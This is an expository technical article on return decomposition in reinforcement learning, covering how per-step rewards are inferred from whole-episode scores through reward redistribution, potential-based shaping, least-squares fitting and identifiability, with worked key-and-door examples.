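# Inferring step-by-step rewards from whole-episode returns

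## Tasks that score only the finished episode

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. The standard theory assumes that a reward follows every action, but in many tasks the agent acts for tens or thousands of steps and then receives a single number that scores the whole attempt. Return decomposition is a family of methods that train a model to split this number into one reward per step, so that the agent can learn from the inferred rewards. The central question about these methods is when they assign rewards to the steps that affected the score rather than to steps that had no effect.

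Step rewards are often missing because a person would have to supply them. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car. A passenger can rate a whole drive, but might well refuse to rate every moment of it, or take too long doing so. Their other example is a user interface with several stages, where asking users to rate each stage makes them impatient and lowers their ratings. Conversations raise the same difficulty. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), a dialogue agent receives its reward on the last turn, and a redistribution rule spreads it over the earlier turns. *RREDCoT* (2026) considers language models that write long chains of reasoning and receive a score of 0 or 1 for the final answer.

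Other tasks can be scored only when the episode ends. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can evaluate the target property of a new molecule until the whole sequence of modifications is complete. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) gives two more examples, the yield of a chemical synthesis and the purity of metal from a refining furnace. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss after hundreds of moves, and the rules give no points for individual moves.

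### A key, a door and the basic vocabulary

In a small example of such a task, an agent starts in a room with a key. On its first step it either picks up the key or leaves it. It then walks down a corridor for 99 steps, choosing the left or right side at each step, which has no effect on the reward. The corridor ends at a door, which opens only if the agent has the key. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut. No other step gives a reward.

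A *state* describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is how far the agent has walked and whether it holds the key. An *action* is a single choice, such as picking up the key. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing, usually a probability for each action in each state. In this example, the agent picks up the key half the time and chooses sides in the corridor by a coin toss. An *episode* is one complete run, from the first room to the door, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards, which here is 1 or 0.

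Many algorithms also use a *discount factor*, γ, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its undiscounted value. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) uses this calculation to show how discounting limits the time scale over which an agent can learn. "Return" without qualification means the undiscounted sum.

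The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and then following the policy. Picking up the key has a Q-value of 1, and leaving it has 0. The *value* of the state is the average Q-value under the policy, here 0.5. An action's *advantage* is its Q-value minus the state's value, or how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage is +0.5 for picking up the key and −0.5 for leaving it. In the corridor, an agent with the key can expect a return of 1 whichever side it takes, so both sides have an advantage of zero.

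Those numbers are one answer to the *temporal credit assignment problem* of dividing the credit for an outcome among the many decisions that came before it. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They also found that researchers agree on the informal idea of credit but disagree on how to measure it. The advantage is one of ten measures they compare.

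The example is a simplified form of Key-to-Door, which Hung and colleagues used to test long-range credit assignment. In their version, the agent collects apples, each worth points, between the key and the door. The prize behind the door varies between later papers (5 points in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021), 10 in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021)), but picking up the key never earns a reward by itself. The versions also differ in what the agent can see. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights* gives the agent an explicit signal that it holds the key. Without that signal, the agent may see the same image at the door whether or not it has the key, so its expected reward depends on history that the image doesn't show.

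### Why one number at the end teaches slowly

A late reward provides a weak, noisy signal about early decisions, which *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes as a long-standing obstacle. This problem affects the two main ways of learning from rewards differently.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters of the policy directly. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, write the basic update for a task with only a final score as

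$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J for the expected return, τ for an episode and R(τ) for its return. Each term in the sum is the change in parameters that would make the action taken at step t more probable, and R(τ) multiplies every term. After a successful run, the update therefore makes picking up the key more likely, along with every arbitrary move left or right in that run.

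Over enough episodes the arbitrary choices cancel out, because success follows a left as often as a right. For the corridor, the number of episodes this takes can be calculated exactly. If each of the 100 choices has one parameter, its log-odds, and starts at even odds, each term in the sum is +½ or −½. The parameter for the key receives an average push of ¼ per episode. Each corridor parameter receives an average push of zero, but every successful episode moves it by ½ one way or the other, which gives the push a variance of ⅛. Summed over the 99 corridor steps and the key step, the variance is about 12.4, which is 199 times the square of the useful push (1/16). Averaging over a batch of independent episodes divides this ratio by the size of the batch, so the agent needs about 200 episodes before the variance is as small as the squared push.

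Subtracting the average return of 0.5 from each score, a standard trick, roughly halves the noise and leaves a ratio of 99. Replacing the return with the advantage would remove the noise entirely in this example, since every corridor step would be multiplied by zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. They add that nobody knows the advantage beforehand, so the agent has to estimate it from the same late scores. Longer episodes make this worse, because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of all the others. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) gives a proof sketch showing that, in tasks whose steps do not influence one another, a longer horizon only adds variance to the noise.

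Rewards from unrelated activity also add noise. Hung and colleagues derived a signal-to-noise ratio for the policy gradient in tasks like Key-to-Door, and found that it falls in inverse proportion to the variance of the unrelated apple rewards once that variance is large. In their experiments, agents with an ordinary recurrent network learned to fetch the key when the apple total varied little from run to run, and did worse as it varied more.

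*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, takes another route. It keeps an estimate of the value of each state and corrects the estimate after every step, without waiting for the episode to end. The correction is proportional to the TD error,

$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

which compares the old estimate V(sₜ) with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Information about the door thus travels backwards, one state at a time. Suppose that all estimates start at zero, that γ is 1 and that each update closes a tenth of the gap. In the first successful episode every error is zero until the door opens, and only the last state in the corridor changes, to 0.1. In the second, the state before it moves to 0.01. The estimate for picking up the key first leaves zero in the hundredth successful episode, and it passes one half only at around the thousandth.

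Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) state in *RUDDER* that the number of TD updates needed to correct the initial error grows exponentially with the delay. The corridor is a milder case because every successful run passes through the same hundred states, so the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to the delay.

Some TD methods speed up learning by applying each error to many recent states at once, giving older states less weight. This assumes that recent actions matter most. Pignatelli and colleagues use an example with a key and a door to show where that assumption fails. An agent that picks up the key and then takes hundreds of idle steps will give the last idle steps more credit than picking up the key.

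### Learning the missing rewards first

Return decomposition addresses the delay itself by learning a reward for each step from a store of finished episodes. Each episode is a list of states and actions with one return. Liu and colleagues and Ren and colleagues describe nearly the same loop. The agent runs its current policy and adds the new episodes to the store. A reward model, usually a neural network, then trains on the store until the numbers it assigns to an episode's steps add up to roughly the episode's return. These numbers are the *step rewards*, which Ren and colleagues call proxy rewards. Next, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy, treating the step rewards as if they came from the environment. The improved policy visits new states, so the loop repeats.

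In the corridor example, suppose the model learns to give a reward of 1 for picking up the key and 0 for everything else. A policy-gradient method can ignore rewards that came before an action, since the action cannot have caused them. This doesn't help when the reward comes at the door, after every choice, but when it comes at the key, the method can leave all 99 corridor steps out of the calculation. The noise then falls from 199 times the signal to the same size as the signal, and one episode provides about as much information as 200 did before.

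But a model that gives the reward of 1 at the door, as the environment does, also gets every total right, and it brings no improvement. The two schemes are return-equivalent, meaning that they give every possible episode the same total. With only a few scored episodes, a model could even reward a turn in the corridor that happened to be common among the successful runs. Matching the totals is therefore not enough to choose between these models.

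A model cannot infer step-by-step rewards from returns that never vary. If the agent needs a key to succeed and has never picked it up, every stored return is zero. For this reason, Pignatelli and colleagues separate exploration, which has to find the first successes, from credit assignment, which has to extract a usable signal from them.

### Networks that read an episode

The simplest reward model looks at one state and one action at a time. Others process the episode as a sequence, mostly using one of two kinds of network. A *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector forward as its memory. Learned gates control how much of the old memory it keeps and how much new input it adds at each step, so information about the key can last until the agent reaches the door.

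A *Transformer* uses attention instead of a running memory. At each position, it computes a weighted mixture of the representations of other positions, with weights that depend on their content. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the reward for a step can depend on anything up to that step but nothing after it.

### The locomotion benchmark

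Most comparisons of these methods use robots simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in 2021 and released it as open source in 2022, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard collection of test environments. A typical robot is HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs. At each step, the policy receives 17 numbers describing the body's position and motion and sets six numbers that drive the joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and never ends early, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page. The ordinary reward, given at every step, combines a reward for forward speed, weighted by 1, with a penalty for effort, weighted by 0.1.

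Gangwani and colleagues turned this into a task with a single score by changing only when rewards arrive. The environment gives zero reward at every step except the last, when it gives the sum of the rewards the robot would have received along the way. Ren and colleagues used the same setup. The best possible behaviour stays the same, and any loss of performance comes from the delay.

That loss is severe. Gangwani and colleagues tested soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that learns action values by TD and uses them to train a policy. On two of the robots, they withheld rewards and delivered the accumulated total at intervals, and performance fell steadily as the intervals grew longer. When the entire reward came at the end of the episode, the algorithm learned no useful behaviour on any of the robots in their main comparison.

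The return in the locomotion benchmark is a sum of step-by-step rewards, each of which depends on what the robot was doing at that moment, so a reward model only has to recover those rewards. This makes the benchmark more like the rated drive than the key-and-door task, where the agent gets no reward when it picks up the key. A method can therefore score well on locomotion without ever having to credit an early action for a reward that comes at a later step.

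## What makes an inferred step reward correct

On the locomotion benchmark, researchers can check inferred step rewards against the simulator's hidden ones. Many other tasks have no such reference. For example, a passenger who rates a whole drive has no hidden rating for each second of it. In the key-and-door task, the only hidden reward comes at the door, where it does not help the agent.

A step reward can be correct in at least four senses. It can equal the reward the environment really gave at that step. It can belong to a set of step rewards that add up to the correct return in every possible episode, which is called return equivalence. It can equal the change in expected return at that step, as in an *optimal redistribution*. Or it can measure the causal effect of the action, compared with what the agent would otherwise have done. Researchers can easily prove that a method meets one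 of these standards and then write as if it met another.

### A door that sometimes jams

The standards give different answers once the key task involves some luck. Suppose that the door jams one time in five, even when the agent has the key, and that the last state of the episode records whether the door opened. The agent still takes the key half the time, so its expected return is 0.4 at the start, 0.8 with the key, and 0 without it. The agent takes the key and the door opens in 40% of episodes, it takes the key and the door jams in 10%, and it leaves the key behind in the other 50%.

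| | Start | Takes key | Leaves key | Each corridor step | Door opens | Door jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal redistribution | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Causal effect, compared with leaving the key | – | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The optimal redistribution rewards each step with the change in expected return. Taking the key raises the expected return from 0.4 to 0.8, an open door raises it from 0.8 to 1, and a jammed door lowers it from 0.8 to 0. For the rewards to sum to the episode's return, some step must also include the 0.4 expected at the start: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 for a success, and 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0 for a jam. Arjona-Medina and colleagues set the Q-value before the first action to zero, which adds the initial 0.4 to the first step's reward. Taking the key then earns 0.8 and leaving it earns 0. The difference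 between the two choices is 0.8 whether or not the first step includes the initial 0.4.

Return equivalence only requires the step rewards to sum to 1 when the door opens and 0 otherwise. It doesn't determine the reward at any single step, so it has no row in the table. The first two rows satisfy it, and so does a scheme that copies the environment's reward but adds 0.3 for a left turn at the tenth corridor step and takes the 0.3 back at the eleventh.

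### Equal totals preserve the best policy

Return equivalence matters because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 1 for rewards that redistribute each episode's return over its steps. How likely a policy is to produce a given episode depends on the policy and on how the environment moves from state to state, and changing the rewards affects neither. So if every episode keeps its total reward, every policy keeps its average total, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

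They also define a weaker form of equivalence, in which only the expected return of each policy has to match. Step rewards can therefore assign credit well without matching the return of every episode. Suppose a model gives 0.8 for taking the key and nothing at the door. A policy that takes the key with probability *p* then averages 0.8*p*, exactly as in the real task. In every episode with the key, the model predicts 0.8 when the true return is 1 or 0. But its reward is the least noisy signal an agent could learn from in this task, because it removes the randomness at the door.

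### Potential-based shaping

Older work on *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to guide a learner, reached a similar guarantee in a different way. Careless bonuses can ruin a task. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. A bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal makes a move forward worth 2 points, while a move back still loses only 1, so the rider can gain points for ever by going back and forth. Something similar happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

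Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that are always safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the amount

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With γ = 1, a rider who gains 3 by moving forward loses 3 by moving back. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the first. If the final potential is zero and all episodes start in the same state, every total shifts by the same constant, so the differences between policies' returns don't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened this result by showing that potential differences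 remain the only safe additions even if the guarantee has to hold for a much smaller set of environments.

Without discounting, shaping and return equivalence nearly coincide. Suppose two reward functions depend only on the current transition and agree on the total reward of every episode. If two routes lead from the start to the same state, any continuation can follow either route, and the functions agree on the total both times. The accumulated difference between them must therefore be the same on arrival by either route, so it depends only on the state and is a potential. This argument doesn't cover rewards that depend on more of the history, so Arjona-Medina and colleagues treat shaping as a special case of reward redistribution.

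Return equivalence is sufficient to preserve the optimal policies, but it is not necessary. For example, doubling every reward changes the returns without changing which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

A good choice of potential can also improve credit assignment. If Φ is the value function of the agent's current policy, the bonus in the key task is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for taking the key and zero in the corridor. At an open door, the potential drops from 0.8 to 0 and the agent receives a reward of 1, for a total of 0.2. At a jammed door, the potential drops by the same amount but there is no reward, so the total is −0.8. These values match the optimal redistribution, except that the redistribution also gives a constant 0.4 at the start.

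The agent does not know its value function, though, and would have little left to learn if it did. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values. If the guess is poor, the agent must still learn most of the values from the late reward, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that learning can remain exponentially slow.

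### When the totals are only nearly right

Learned models do not match returns exactly, so the guarantee needs an approximate version. Write G(τ) for the true return of an episode τ and Ĝ(τ) for the sum of its inferred step rewards. Suppose that the two differ by at most *e* on every episode that any policy can reach. Let J(π) and Ĵ(π) be the averages of G and Ĝ over the episodes that a policy π produces. Both averages use the same probabilities, so they also differ by at most *e*. Now let π\* be the policy that is truly best and π̂ the policy that is best according to the model. Then

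$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)-e\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)-e\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-2e$$

The outer steps each swap a true average for a modelled one, which loses at most *e*. The middle step holds because π̂ scores at least as well as any other policy under the model. Training on the inferred rewards therefore loses at most 2*e*. If training stops short of the model's best policy by δ, the loss is at most 2*e* + δ.

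No smaller bound is possible in general. Suppose one action leads to a return of 1 and another to 0.8, and the model predicts 0.9 for both, so *e* is 0.1. An agent that relies on these predictions could pick the worse action and lose 0.2, which is 2*e*.

The most important part of the condition is that it covers *every* reachable episode. The usual measure of a model's error is its average over stored episodes, which can be tiny even when the model badly overrates some behaviour missing from those episodes. Maximising the model's reward pushes a policy towards that behaviour. The bound also assumes undiscounted sums, so an agent that discounts rewards can prefer a different policy even when *e* is zero.

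A model can have a large *e* without being harmful. The model that gives 0.8 for the key and nothing at the door is off by 0.8 whenever the door jams. The bound then allows a loss of 1.6, which is more than the whole task is worth, but the actual loss is zero.

### Equal totals are no evidence of good credit

Assigning the entire return to the last step, as the original task does, gives *e* = 0 and satisfies Theorem 1 exactly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that moving all the rewards of an ordinary task to the end preserves its optimal policies, provided that the state records the rewards received so far.

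Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, tested how moving rewards to later steps affects learning. They delivered each reward *k* steps late and gave any remaining rewards when the episode ended. In one task, the agent sees a random number at each of 256 steps and has to name which of eight intervals contains it. The best policy is the same for every delay, yet agents trained with a standard policy-gradient algorithm did worse as the delay grew. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance did not decline steadily with delay. Wang and colleagues suggest that such continuous control tasks may be inherently robust to delay. Moving rewards within an episode without changing their total can therefore have effects ranging from no harm to a serious slowdown in learning, and a low prediction error on returns, even on new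 episodes, does not show which steps the model credits.

Misplaced rewards can be worse than late ones. *Spurious credit* is step reward given to a step that neither earned reward nor changed the expected return. The 0.3 for a left turn in the corridor is spurious, and so is the −0.3 that cancels it. Uniform redistribution gives every step an equal share of the return, so each corridor step of a successful run gets about 0.01, all of it spurious. The full reward at the door is not spurious, because that step earned it.

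The harm from spurious credit depends on the learner. For an agent that sums all later rewards without discounting, the +0.3 and the −0.3 cancel, but an agent that looks only at the immediate reward will learn to turn left. If the model never subtracts the 0.3 later, the totals are wrong as well, and the policy that maximizes the inferred rewards may no longer be the best one for the task.

### Leaving no reward to wait for

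Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, besides keeping totals equal, it makes the expected sum of future rewards zero after every state and action. In their example, a workshop repairs watches and sells them at a known price, but the costs of repair and delivery are uncertain. If the owner records the average delivery cost at the time of repair, no further cost is expected, and the owner can judge whether repairs pay off by averaging the costs recorded at the repair step alone.

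Theorem 2 identifies the rewards that achieve this. Take a task with a single payment at the end, a fixed policy π, and step rewards that may depend on the current state and action and on the previous pair. Such a return-equivalent redistribution is optimal exactly when the expected step reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

where q^π is the Q-value in the original task. To see why, consider the expected total of an episode after step t. In the original task it is q^π(sₜ, aₜ), because the only payment is still to come. After redistribution it has the same size but consists of the rewards already given plus those expected later. If the later part is zero, the rewards so far must add up to q^π(sₜ, aₜ), and each new reward must be the difference between two successive Q-values. Conversely, if every reward is such a difference, the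 future rewards add up to the last Q-value minus the current one. The expectation of that is zero, since the current Q-value is already the average of what can follow.

The formula includes the previous state and action because the correct reward for a step can depend on them. Suppose an agent throws a ball at a target, hitting it 90% of the time with a careful throw and 10% of the time with a careless one, and a hit is worth 1. The expected return is 0.9 after a careful throw, so a hit adds 0.1. It is 0.1 after a careless throw, so a hit adds 0.9. If the final state records the hit but not the throw, a Markov reward has to give one number *h* for every hit and one number *m* for every miss. Zero expected future reward then requires both 0.9*h* + 0.1*m* = 0 and 0.1*h* + 0.9*m* = 0. The only solution is *h* = *m* = 0, which cannot reproduce the returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove more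 generally that an optimal redistribution usually cannot be Markov. A reward model that takes one state and one action at a time as input therefore cannot represent it in many tasks, however much data it has. The key task is an exception because the state includes whether the agent holds the key.

Theorem 3 explains what an agent gains. Under an optimal redistribution, the new Q-value of an action is simply its expected immediate reward, and this equals the original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state:

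$$q^\pi_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]=q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-\psi^\pi(s_t)$$

Here ψ^π(sₜ) is the average Q-value of the previous step, given that the agent has arrived in sₜ. It is the same for every action, so it cancels when actions are compared, and the advantages are the same as in the original task. The agent can average the rewards it receives right after taking the key and right after leaving it behind, instead of passing information back through the corridor. This shortcut is safe only if the redistribution is optimal or close to it, whereas Theorem 1 holds for every return-equivalent scheme.

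### Credit compared with what

Optimal redistribution rewards luck as well as good decisions. In the key task, the agent receives 0.2 if the door opens and −0.8 if it jams, though nothing it does at the door affects which happens. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) separates skill from luck by treating chance as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature". The return of an episode is the value of its first state plus the advantages of the agent's actions and of nature's moves. The return of a successful run splits into 0.4 for the starting value, 0.4 for skill and 0.2 for luck. If the door jams, only the luck term changes, to −0.8.

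The same split applies to the formula in Theorem 2. With V for the value of a state, and no reward before the end,

$$q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\underbrace{V^\pi(s_t)-q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}_{\text{luck in reaching }s_t}+\underbrace{q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^\pi(s_t)}_{\text{advantage of }a_t}$$

The luck averages to zero over many episodes. In any one episode it can be much larger than the advantage, so the step rewards from a single episode are often a poor guide to how good its actions were.

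If only the agent's contribution should count, the natural measure is the action's causal effect on the outcome, which depends on the alternative it is compared with. Compared with leaving the key, taking it is worth 0.8. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) instead compares an action with the policy's usual behaviour, which makes its causal effect on the expected return equal to the advantage. Since the agent already takes the key half the time, that gives 0.4. The gap between the two measures grows as the agent learns. When it takes the key 90% of the time, the advantage of doing so is only 0.08, although the key is just as necessary. Later behaviour also matters. Pignatelli and colleagues note that picking up a key means little if the policy never opens the door.

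*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) makes the comparison within a single episode. The method replays the episode with some actions replaced by ones drawn from a baseline policy, and keeps the original chance events for as long as the replay matches what happened. When the baseline is the agent's own policy, half of the replays leave the key. After a run in which the door opened, those replays fail, so taking the key gets a credit of 0.5. After a jam the credit is 0, because leaving the key would have failed too. The average over both outcomes is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is again the advantage. With a baseline that always leaves the key, the credit is 1 after a success and 0 after a jam, so the average is 0.8.

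When several actions matter jointly, Li and colleagues divide the credit using *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory. An action's Shapley value is the average difference that replacing it makes, taken over all the combinations of other actions that could be replaced along with it. They require that the method give no credit to actions without an effect and some to the rest. Credit must also grow with the size of the effect and with how far the action departs from what the baseline would probably have done.

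Li and colleagues give an example in which this view conflicts with the advantage. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the right final action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the "luck" branch, a coin toss decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, whatever it does. For an agent that acts at random, both branches have an expected return of 0.5. The first action therefore has an advantage of zero, and an optimal redistribution for that policy gives it only the starting value. Li and colleagues argue that the first action deserves more credit in a successful run on the skill branch than in one on the luck branch, and they report that, of the methods they tested, only theirs assigns this extra credit.

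Their preference makes sense for an agent that will improve, since the skill branch is worth 1 to an agent that has learned the final action. The zero is still correct for the random policy. Once the agent picks the right final action more often than not, the advantage of the skill branch becomes positive, and step rewards fitted to the old policy are out of date.

Causal credit is also the hardest kind to obtain from data. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how informative a measure of influence is and how easily an agent can learn it from experience. Q-values need only the statistical association between actions and outcomes. A causal effect also depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which finished episodes don't record.

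## Fitting step rewards by least squares, and what the sums leave undetermined

For N stored episodes with returns G₁, …, G_N, a reward model that looks at one state and one action at a time usually trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(G_i-\sum_{t}\hat r(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big)^2$$

where r̂(s, a) is the step reward for taking action a in state s, and the inner sum runs over the steps of episode i. Only sums enter this *sum-matching loss*, so it has no term that concerns a single step. One HalfCheetah episode supplies one number for 1,000 step rewards. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because there are so many more steps than labels. Many different step rewards reach the same loss, and a neural network settles on one of them for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as its architecture and its starting weights.

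When there are few enough states and actions to list, the fit is an ordinary linear regression. Each state-action pair gets its own unknown reward, and a vector x(τ) records how many times episode τ visits each pair. The predicted return is then the product x(τ)·r̂. Efroni and colleagues add a penalty L‖r̂‖² on large rewards, known as a ridge penalty, which gives the problem a single solution:

$$\hat r=(X^\top X+L\,I)^{-1}X^\top G$$

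Here X is the table with one row of visit counts per episode, I is the identity matrix and G is the list of returns. As L shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches the *minimum-norm fit*, which has the smallest sum of squared rewards among the fits with the lowest error.

### Four episodes and one hidden reward

Consider a task with two steps. The agent first chooses A or B, then C or D. Only A pays, and it pays 1. The episodes AC and AD therefore return 1, and BC and BD return 0. If the data contain all four, a perfect fit has to satisfy

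$$r_A+r_C=1,\quad r_A+r_D=1,\quad r_B+r_C=0,\quad r_B+r_D=0$$

The first two equations make C and D equal, and the first and third put A exactly 1 above B. The fourth adds nothing new. Every solution has the form

$$r_A=1+k,\quad r_B=k,\quad r_C=r_D=-k$$

for some number k. A million more episodes would only repeat the same four equations. The returns determine how the alternatives at each step compare, but they leave open how much of the reward belongs to the first step and how much to the second.

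If an agent always completes both steps, k makes no difference, because every full episode keeps its true total. The number k is a potential, in the sense of Ng and colleagues, at the midpoint of the episode. The agent gains k when it arrives there and loses k when it leaves.

The choice of k matters if the agent can stop halfway. With k = 2, the step rewards are 3 for A, 2 for B and −2 for both C and D. Choosing B and stopping scores 2, while a full episode with A scores 1, but their true returns are 0 and 1 respectively. If the agent can stop after either choice, the error does no harm, because A followed by stopping scores highest, at 3, and has a true return of 1. If the agent can stop only after B, then B followed by stopping scores highest but earns nothing. This cannot happen on HalfCheetah, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

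Extra assumptions can determine k. The minimum-norm fit takes k = −¼, which gives A ¾, B −¼, and C and D ¼ each. The credit to C and D is spurious, though harmless in full episodes. Knowing that no step reward is negative works much better here. BC and BD return 0, so B, C and D must all be 0, and A must be 1. This argument depends on having episodes that return 0, the lowest possible total.

### Data with only AC and BD

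Now suppose the data contain only AC, with return 1, and BD, with return 0. The minimum-norm fit splits each return evenly, so A and C get ½ each, and B and D get 0. This fit reproduces both returns exactly, but it predicts ½ for both AD and BC, whose true returns are 1 and 0, respectively.

An agent that can choose any episode still does well, because the model scores AC highest and AC does return 1. Suppose, though, that C is available only after B. The agent must then choose between AD, BC and BD, and the model scores AD and BC equally. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of BC, it loses 1. The model's largest error on any episode is e = ½, so this loss equals 2e, the maximum allowed by the bound in the previous section.

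These data leave two directions in which the rewards can move without changing the fit. In the order A, B, C, D, they are

$$u=(1,\,1,\,-1,\,-1),\qquad w=(1,\,-1,\,-1,\,1)$$

Moving along u changes k but not the return of any full episode. Each unit moved along w raises the return of AD by 2 and lowers that of BC by 2, while leaving AC and BD unchanged. The minimum-norm fit is (½, 0, ½, 0), and adding ¼u and ¼w to it gives the true reward, (1, 0, 0, 0). The fit's error on AD and BC comes entirely from the missing ¼w.

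### Which gaps more episodes can close

The same division exists in any task where the return is a sum of step rewards. A change v to the rewards leaves the total of episode τ unchanged when x(τ)·v = 0. The changes that satisfy this for every stored episode form the *null space* of X. Some of them satisfy it for every possible episode. Data about full episodes cannot rule those out, but they do not harm any policy that completes its episodes. The rest come from gaps in the data, and new episodes can remove them.

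The data determine an episode's return exactly when its visit counts are a weighted sum of the visit counts in the data. If the data contain only AC and BD, they don't determine the return of AD. Adding one AD episode determines the returns of both AD and BC, because the counts for BC equal those for AC plus BD minus AD. The prediction for BC is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which is correct even though the agent has never tried BC. This inference assumes that each step has the same reward whatever came before it, and would fail if C were worth more after B than after A.

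Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly what an observer who knows the return of every possible episode still cannot determine about the rewards. They consider discounted returns and rewards that depend on a state, an action and the next state. Only two kinds of change to the rewards leave every return the same. One is potential-based shaping in which every starting state has potential zero, and the other is any change to the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach.

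Both appear in the early-stopping example. The number k is the shaping, and stopping halfway is a transition that no episode in the original task could reach. Consistent shaping would subtract k from the reward for stopping, because the potential has to return to zero at the end. The data don't show this subtraction, so a model that gives stopping a reward of 0 overrates it by k.

Labels for parts of episodes would remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between fragments of episodes, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof assumes that the comparer's errors follow a particular formula, in which mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows.

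Skalse and colleagues also examine using a reward learned in one environment in another. If the second environment leads to very different states, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in biases. Even a small change can do harm when the data determine only the expected reward of each action. In the task where the door jams one time in five, assigning a reward of 0.8 to the key gives every policy the correct expected return. If a new door jams half the time, the correct reward for the key is only 0.5, but the model still assigns 0.8. Skalse and colleagues show that in such cases the learned reward can be wrong by any amount wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

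### A confidence bound for predicted returns

Efroni and colleagues turn the regression into a statement about how wrong a predicted return can be. Let M be the number of state-action pairs and H the number of steps in an episode, and suppose that each step reward is a random number between 0 and 1 with a fixed average r(s, a). Write Z for the matrix XᵀX + L I. With probability at least 1 − δ/10, the following holds for every number of episodes N at once:

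$$\sqrt{(r-\hat r)^\top Z\,(r-\hat r)}\;\le\;\ell,\qquad \ell=\sqrt{\tfrac{MH}{4}\log\frac{10\,(1+NH^2/L)}{\delta}}+\sqrt{LM}$$

The matrix Z makes this a strict limit on errors in directions that the data cover well and a loose one elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted return of any episode is at most

$$|x(\tau)\cdot\hat r-x(\tau)\cdot r|\;\le\;\ell\,\sqrt{x(\tau)^\top Z^{-1}x(\tau)}$$

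The square root on the right is the episode's *width*. It depends only on visit counts, so anyone can compute it for an episode with no score.

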